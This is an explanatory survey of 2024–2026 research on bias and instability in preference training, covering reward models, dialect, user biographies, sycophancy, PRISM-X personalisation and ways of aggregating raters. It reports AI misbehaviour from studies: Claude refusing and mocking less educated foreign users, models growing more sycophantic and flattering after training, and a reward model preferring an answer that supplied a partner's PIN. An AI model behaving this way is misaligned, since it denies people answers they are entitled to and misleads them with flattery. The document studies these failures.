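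The 17 reward models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in the dialect version than in mainstream English, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone, one model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher in the dialect version.

All 17 models also scored the converted answers lower than the mainstream originals, with effect sizes between 0.44 and 1.03 (0.8 is conventionally considered large). They scored mainstream replies higher even when the prompt was in the dialect. Some speakers may want mainstream replies, like the students who preferred a chatbot in standard English, but even they don't benefit from a reward model that is worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

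Mire and colleagues got a different result with texts written by people. They used reward models to score 2,365 social media posts and speech transcripts in African American English, each paired with a mainstream English version written by a person. Six models gave higher scores to mainstream English, nine to the dialect, and two showed no significant difference. Students who spoke the dialect had rated the respelling program's text only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have given that text lower scores because it looked odd rather than because it was in African American English. But the human-written test had no prompts, and its texts were unlike chatbot answers. Making equally unnatural changes to mainstream text would help to show whether the dialect or the unnaturalness lowered the scores.

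The three models with "DPO" in their names provide some evidence about the cause, because a DPO model's reward reflects only what changed during preference training and largely leaves out any preference the model had before. These three scored mainstream English higher on the converted texts (effect sizes of 0.48 to 0.62) but the dialect higher on the texts people had written (0.14 to 0.49). Preference training seems to have changed how the models treat dialect, but not consistently against it. Mire and colleagues suggest that preference datasets contain too little African American English, which could explain the lower accuracy without any prejudice among the raters.

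### Accuracy for users with different backgrounds

An assistant could also give some people worse answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) tested this by placing short user biographies before multiple-choice questions and varying the user's education, English proficiency and country. There were 1,000 questions on science and 817 on common misconceptions. The study used three models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's small Llama 3 8B.

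One experiment used pairs of biographies that differed only in education, with the same hobbies and nearly the same wording. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
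| Llama 3 8B, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Claude had the largest drop, for a less educated Iranian. GPT-4 hardly changed. Llama's accuracy in science fell for everyone, and by more for the educated American than for the less educated one, so simply including a biography seems to have made it less accurate.

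The wording of the biography also mattered. With a different set of biographies, Claude answered about 80% of the science questions correctly for less educated Iranians, instead of 69%. GPT-4 did lose some accuracy with this set, and scored between 93.1% and 94.1% for less educated users from the US, Iran and China. For highly educated users, country made almost no difference to the accuracy of GPT-4 or Llama, while Claude did worse for Iranians but not for Chinese users. On the misconception questions, all three models did significantly worse for non-native speakers of English than with no biography.

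Across the experiments, Claude declined to choose an answer almost 11% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when it was given no user biography. In the same two conditions, GPT-4 declined 0.03% and 0.19% of the time, and Llama 1.83% and 1.95%. Refusals did not count as correct answers, so they explain part of Claude's lower accuracy. Poole-Dayan and colleagues classified 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users as condescending or mocking. Some imitated broken English, and one included a stage direction describing the imitation. This suggests that Claude sometimes role-played the person in the biography, which could also have led it to give wrong answers in character.

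OpenAI and Anthropic both trained their models on preference ratings, yet GPT-4 and Claude behaved very differently, so preference training alone doesn't explain the result. The experiment tested only finished models, so it can't show which stage of training was responsible. It also told the models the user's background outright, using biographies mostly written by GPT-4 when asked to describe a "very uneducated" person. Real users seldom introduce themselves like this, though an assistant that remembers past conversations may have similar information. A stated background also doesn't affect every kind of answer. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a user's education had only small and inconsistent effects on models' political answers, while the user's stated ideology had a large one.

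### Are simpler explanations worse?

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, audited how GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5 32B explain mathematics and science to invented students in India and the United States. Each of the 200 student profiles combined income with characteristics such as caste or race, college and disability. In one task the model chose which of five difficulty levels suited the student, and in the other it wrote an explanation.

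Students with low incomes got simpler material from every model in both countries, with differences of 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations. When several disadvantages were combined, the reading level of the material differed by up to 2.55 school grades between the most and least privileged profiles. At the Indian Institutes of Technology, students with low incomes or from oppressed castes got explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than their privileged classmates did, even though the entrance exam is highly competitive and income is a very poor guide to whether students there can follow the mathematics.

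A lower reading level does not mean a worse explanation, however. The audit averaged three readability formulas, of which the best known is

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59.

Cutting the average sentence from 20 words to 13.5 lowers this score by 2.5 grades even if the mathematics is identical. A student who went to school in Hindi may well prefer the shorter sentences. Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that reward models gave jargon more credit than people did. But if the simpler version leaves out steps or harder ideas, the student loses something, and the readability formulas don't distinguish that loss from a change in wording alone.

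The difficulty task is more worrying, because the model picked easier problems and solutions for some students without seeing any of their work. Teachers could check whether the written explanations are worse by marking them for correctness and completeness without seeing the profiles. Students from richer and poorer families could then learn from both versions and take the same test.

Gupta and colleagues found similar results across four models and infer that the bias comes from training practices common to the field. Three of the four models come from OpenAI, which weakens this evidence, and all four learned from large amounts of internet text.

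Internet text could also explain a related result about writing style. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of Reddit posts and YouTube captions and had them write the rest. Some texts came from communities about poverty and frugality, and others from communities about pursuits such as golf and sailing. The models adapted their style only slightly. With longer openings, they came closer to the style of the richer communities. The researchers inferred social class from the topic, so some of the difference may come from writing about money troubles or hobbies rather than from class.

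### Pretraining text, example answers, ratings and instructions

Developers of some open models release a copy after each stage of training, which lets researchers see when a bias appears. Some political leanings are present after the first stage, when a model has only been trained to predict text. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that one such model gave the answer typical of very liberal Democrats to 82% of political questions. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), the political stances of a model at this stage correlated strongly (0.92) with those in its training documents. The correlation doesn't prove that the documents caused the stances, but preference raters can't have caused them, because the model had not yet had any preference training.

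The next stage, instruction tuning, trains the model to imitate example answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through this stage and then through preference training. Instruction tuning quickly and substantially changed the views the models expressed, and the changes depended on the examples. Training one model on conversations collected from ChatGPT users raised its average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, while training it on a set of machine-written examples raised its probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

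Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training on two popular datasets, including Anthropic's human-rated dataset from 2022, then changed the models' stances much less. They describe the changes as minimal, but their table includes rises of 0.20 and 0.27 in support on climate change under two of the three methods. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually expressed similar values, a problem that Community Alignment's varied answers are meant to solve. When the researchers made pairs with clearly opposed values, DPO raised one model's support on immigration by 0.53. Preference training can therefore change a model's values a great deal when the paired answers express clearly different values.

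Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, made a similar before-and-after comparison for sycophancy. They tested whether three open models abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' stated opinions and flattered people who asked for advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The table shows how often each model agreed with the user's opinion after each training stage.

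| Model | Text prediction only | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

OLMo's biggest increase came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check. But preference training added 7.2 points for Tülu, so its effect varies between models. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than human preferences. That is reasonable for these models, but Bhatia and colleagues point out that widely used preference datasets often contain machine-made answers and scores. The results may not apply to training on clicks from real users, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

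Written instructions to raters could also shift the views a model expresses, whoever the raters are. If a conservative rater and a liberal rater both followed OpenAI's rule against denigrating members of a group, their ratings would push the model in the same direction. Comparing the same people's ratings under different instructions would show how much the rule contributes.

To show that the choice of raters causes these differences, researchers have to change the raters and keep everything else the same. The experiment with American and German raters came closest to doing this, and it found small shifts that might not recur with new people. Santurkar and colleagues' comparison of models with survey groups can't show that raters are the cause, and neither can the tests with user biographies and student profiles.

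Even a well-controlled experiment on one model could miss part of the raters' influence, because companies also train models on other models' answers. Liu and colleagues trained models to favour one group's opinions, had them answer ordinary tasks, including school mathematics problems, and then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up some of the same political, religious and educational leanings, although their training data contained no opinion questions. An assistant's views may therefore partly reflect those of people who rated a different model's answers, possibly at another company.

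## Whether ratings are stable, and whether personal or pooled training serves people better

If an assistant reflects the tastes of whoever rated its answers, training it on each user's own ratings might serve that user better. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inviting back the participants of PRISM, who had rated 21 models in late 2023. In September 2025, 530 of them returned to compare models trained on those ratings.

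### Personal and pooled training compared

Each participant talked to four versions of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta:

- The base version was the model as Meta released it.
- The pooled version had further DPO training on everyone's PRISM ratings together.
- The personal version had DPO training on the same ratings, with a separate code for each participant.
- The prompted version had no further training. Its hidden instructions described the participant, either by facts such as age, gender and employment or in a summary that GPT-4o wrote from the participant's PRISM data. Some participants got a larger Llama model here.

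The personal code is a string of numbers that the model reads like ten extra words before the participant's message. Every code mixes the same set of building blocks in different proportions, so ratings from one person can help the model learn about others with similar tastes. In simplified form, training minimises

loss = α × (DPO loss with the person's own code) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with a generic code)

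where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The generic code captures what most people like and lets the model answer strangers.

Participants did not know which version was which. In each of four rounds, they sent one opening message to all four versions and picked the best reply. They then continued the conversations, ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. The rounds covered a subject of the participant's choice, the participant's values, a controversial issue and emotional wellbeing.

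| Version | Share of rounds in which its first reply won | Rating of the conversation, relative to base |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Pooled training alone produced three-quarters of the gain in ratings. Personal data added 1.46 points out of 100, which was statistically significant in the ratings but not in the rankings. When one of the two trained versions won the first reply, the personal version won 53% of the time.

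People may agree about most of what makes a good answer. But PRISM held fewer than 50 ratings per person, which is little data for learning one person's taste. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled version may already adapt to individuals indirectly, because people with different tastes ask about different things. The result applies best to people who resemble the pool. About 60% of the returning participants had a degree, only five had not finished secondary school, and 14 were born in Asia.

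Describing participants' demographics to the model lowered its ratings. This prompted version averaged 52, compared with 59 for the GPT-4o summary, roughly 59 for the base version and 65 for the personal version. This fits HUMAINE's finding that raters' profiles did not help predict their choices. However, the prompted version also wrote shorter replies, and larger, newer models probably make better use of such descriptions.

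### Length, flattery and friendliness

Length explains part of the trained versions' advantage. Their first replies averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base version. Every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that participants would choose a reply by 1.57, so 49 extra characters would multiply them by

1.57^0.49 = 1.25.

The pooled version's odds of winning were 1.31 times the base version's, and the personal version's were 1.46 times. By a rough estimate, length accounts for most of the pooled version's lead and a little over half of the personal version's. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the pooled version's lead shrank more than the personal version's, which remained significant.

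Training also changed the models' conversational style. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The table compares the two trained versions with the other two. It also shows how ratings varied with each trait when length and the other traits were held constant.

| Trait | Increase with training | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
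| Specific, tailored content | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

Relationship-seeking means acting as a friend rather than a tool, for instance by claiming shared experiences. The trained versions led the other two by about 6.9 points on average, so sycophancy might account for a sixth of that lead and specific content for about a third. These are correlations, and people who enjoy a conversation may prompt the chatbot to reply in a friendlier way.

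This measure of sycophancy includes excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement as well as flattery. Stock compliments barely affected scores in the original PRISM data, so people may be rewarding agreement more than praise. Kirk and colleagues warn that flattery and friendliness may harm people over months of use, which ratings collected within an hour can't measure.

### How firm the preferences were

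Participants' general wishes about how an AI should behave seem to have changed little in two years. When Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is a lenient test, because people may readily endorse their own words, and 47% made some edits when invited to. Still, participants had gained a good deal of experience with chatbots in that time, with the share using them daily rising from 5% to 32%.

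Participants were less consistent when judging particular conversations. Within a single round, the conversation a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time.

That figure served as a ceiling for judging simulated raters. GPT-4o played each participant, using their demographic profile and their own account of their values. When it ranked the participant's actual conversations, it picked the same favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When it held its own conversations with the four versions, it picked the same favourite 32.3% of the time.

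Yet the four versions' overall strengths, as estimated from the simulated rankings, correlated with the human results at 0.98 or higher. Individual errors can cancel out in an average, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Suppose one group chooses an answer 80% of the time, an equally large group chooses it 20% of the time, and a model predicts the reverse. The model gets the overall share of 50% right but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Simulated raters may therefore be good enough to compare models in general but not to personalise one.

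In its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the version in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position best 7.2% of the time, while people's choices were spread fairly evenly across positions. GPT-4o tended to discuss subjects such as universal basic income and remote work, whereas people also raised abortion, immigration and Israel–Palestine. It also flattered the models far more than people did.

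When a real participant became more flattering, the model's next reply tended to become more flattering too, but when a simulated participant did, the reply tended to become less flattering. A developer who tests for sycophancy only with simulated users could therefore miss flattery that escalates between the model and real users. GPT-4o is old by now, and simulators trained on real conversations may behave more like people.

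### Ratings that may not be preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings do not record a settled preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. People also form opinions on the spot, from whatever the wording brings to mind. A reward model treats all these answers the same way.

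People with settled preferences should score the same reply similarly each time they see it. In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical replies from the same model to the same prompt. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the cases, mostly greetings and thanks, as reflecting no real opinion, and 14 as opinions constructed on the spot.

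These cases can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The scores may also have depended on the other replies on the screen. For example, a bland greeting can look good beside a worse one. Such shifts matter less when training uses only comparisons between replies shown together.

The paper gives two conflicting estimates of how often ratings in PRISM are inconsistent. In its main count, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) are inconsistent, but in a robustness check with the same threshold for prompt similarity, the rate is 55% of 43,933 pairs. PRISM's 8,011 conversations each began with up to four replies, which could produce about 48,000 pairs of different replies to the same prompt. The larger count probably includes many of these pairs, and raters are supposed to score different replies differently.

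The other test used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful). Many of the requests were borderline. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from the wording. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other request in the pair.

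A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and raters may have disagreed. Average ratings for the two reactor requests differed by 15 points, which suggests that many raters saw a real difference between them. Average ratings for a pair about security research differed by only 1 point, yet 22% of people rated the two more than 30 points apart, which looks more like genuine instability.

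### The 18.6% figure

To find out whether unstable ratings change the outcome, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each rater an inconsistency score for each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

They then split the raters at the median. According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points.

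Their appendix supports smaller figures. The 13.19 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by half that, or about 6.6 points. For the labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority's verdict. Drawing only from the consistent half, as the filter does, flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. The headline figure of 18.7% seems to add the two, though only the first 17 flips come from the filter. Removing half the raters at random would also flip some borderline labels, so the effect of inconsistency is probably smaller still.

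The inconsistency score can also be higher for a careful rater than for a careless one. Suppose rater A gives 80 to every request about self-harm and 20 to every request about privacy, however mild or serious. Rater B gives 20 to the mild requests and 80 to the serious ones on both themes. A's inconsistency is 0 because A's ratings don't vary within a theme. B's is 1 or more, although B paid closer attention to what each request asked for.

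This could also explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher. PluriHarms deliberately includes mild requests on grim subjects, and a rater who judges requests by subject will rate those as harmful. The repeated greetings in PRISM are much better evidence of unstable ratings than this score.

### Whom a filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues found no clear link between raters' inconsistency and their education, income or ethnicity. The estimated effects of education and income were smaller than their standard errors. But with only 97 raters in the analysis, filtering out inconsistent raters could still remove some groups more than others without the researchers detecting it.

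Gender showed the largest estimated difference of any demographic trait, with women's inconsistency 0.044 higher than men's, though this gap could be due to chance. It is not negligible, since it is about half the standard deviation between individual raters (about 0.09). If the estimate were right, removing the more inconsistent half of raters would remove roughly 60% of the women and 40% of the men, assuming equal numbers of each and scores that follow a bell curve.

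The filter mostly removes lenient raters, because less consistent raters also tended to give lower harm ratings (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65). A company that used the filter would train a stricter assistant, even if the remaining raters had the same mix of education, income and ethnicity as before.

Researchers who treat disagreement as information object to such filters. Li and colleagues found that people with more education, men and liberals tended to rate requests as less harmful, while people who had experienced more online abuse rated them as more harmful. These differences are systematic, but raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. Most disagreement could therefore still come from individual taste, unstable ratings or carelessness.

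The strongest evidence against heavy filtering comes from *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025), which tested three common filters on two datasets with known spammers: part of the DICES safety ratings (19 spammers among 123 raters) and a survey of crowdworkers (40 among 207). The filters often removed honest raters who disagreed with the majority. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters. Beyond that, the average rating drifted away from the honest raters' average.

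Most spammers gave ratings that looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, which made them more consistent than honest raters. Testing whether raters answer the same question the same way twice would therefore not catch someone who always clicks "safe".

These filters relied largely on agreement between raters, so the results aren't evidence against asking the same person the same question twice. Repeating questions compares people only with themselves and doesn't penalise unusual views. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items. Repeating 5% would add about $250 to a $5,000 job. This method, combined with a separate check for people who always give the same answer, seems fairer than the filter used for the 18.6% figure.

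### One average, the worst-off group, a lottery or a list

Raters whose scores never change can still disagree with each other, and a developer then needs a rule for combining their views. In an invented example, three groups each score three assistants out of 10 and always prefer the one they score higher.

| Group | Share of raters | Assistant X | Assistant Y | Assistant Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
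| A | 40% | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 35% | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 25% | 6 | 1 | 8 |

**One average reward.** Groups A and C prefer X to Y, so X wins 65% of those comparisons. Y beats Z 75% of the time, and Z beats X 60% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the assistants by their average win rate:

- X: (65% + 40%) / 2 = 52.5%
- Y: (35% + 75%) / 2 = 55%
- Z: (60% + 25%) / 2 = 42.5%

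Y comes first, although group C gives it 1 out of 10 and its average score is the lowest, at 5.45, against 5.80 for X and 5.70 for Z. The votes record which assistant each group prefers but not how strongly. Post-stratification would correct the groups' shares but still produce a single average.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) that a single reward model must misrepresent a group with distinctive tastes, and that the guaranteed minimum error grows as the group's share shrinks. In one of their experiments, a majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews and ignored length.

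**Protecting the worst-off group.** Chakraborty and colleagues instead group raters by their choices, without needing to know their backgrounds, and train a reward model for each group. They then train the assistant to raise the lowest of the groups' rewards. In the example, the lowest scores are 2 for X, 1 for Y and 4 for Z, so this rule picks Z. Group A, the largest, gets a score of 4 under Z instead of the 9 it would get under X.

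A very small group with extreme tastes could decide the outcome for everyone. The rule also requires comparing rewards between groups. Only the gaps between rewards matter in the Bradley-Terry model, so raters' choices alone can't show which group is worst off, and someone has to decide where each group's scale begins.

**A maximal lottery.** This rule picks an assistant at random, with probabilities chosen so that no rival would beat the pick more than half the time on average. In the example, the probabilities are 50% for X, 20% for Y and 30% for Z. Against X, for instance, the lottery wins

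0.5 × 50% + 0.2 × 35% + 0.3 × 60% = 50%.

The lottery can handle a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, which a single ranking can't represent. But a user may get an assistant they dislike, unless the developer treats the lottery as a list of good models to choose from. Small changes in the pool can also have large effects. If the groups' shares were 49%, 30% and 21%, X would have a 58% chance of being picked. If they were 51%, 29% and 20%, X would beat both rivals and be picked every time.

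Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which maximises the win rate in whichever group it does worst. They divided votes from LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust one spread its probability over four models, which lowered average performance somewhat but improved the result in the least satisfied language group. The developer still has to decide which groups to protect.

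A leaderboard can serve different groups by placing different models near the top. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example in which 60% of users rank six models from a (best) to f (worst) and the other 40% rank them in reverse. A Bradley-Terry ranking puts a, b and c on top, the three models the 40% like least. Under the researchers' rule, a list of k models fails if more than 1/k of users prefer the same omitted model to everything on it. This list of three fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three.

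In the three-group example, a list of Y and X passes, because only group C's 25% would prefer Z to both. If people can choose from the list, the groups get scores of 9, 8 and 6, while no single assistant gives every group more than 4. The drawbacks are that users have to try several models and that the rule doesn't protect small groups such as C, which would still rather have Z.

Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users from LMArena data, with a different typical ranking for each of 20 kinds of prompt. In some simulations, the usual Bradley-Terry ranking broke the rule for the top four or five models, while their own methods never did. They prove a much looser guarantee for one of these methods. Even at its tightest, it allows about 64 times the share of dissatisfied users that the rule permits, so it guarantees nothing for lists of fewer than 64 models.

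Their method also needs several comparisons from each user, chosen based on earlier answers, so a platform can't apply it to votes it has already collected. And it assumes that a user who prefers one model to another always does so. In PRISM-X, when people rated and ranked the same four conversations, the one they rated highest differed from the one they ranked first almost a third of the time.
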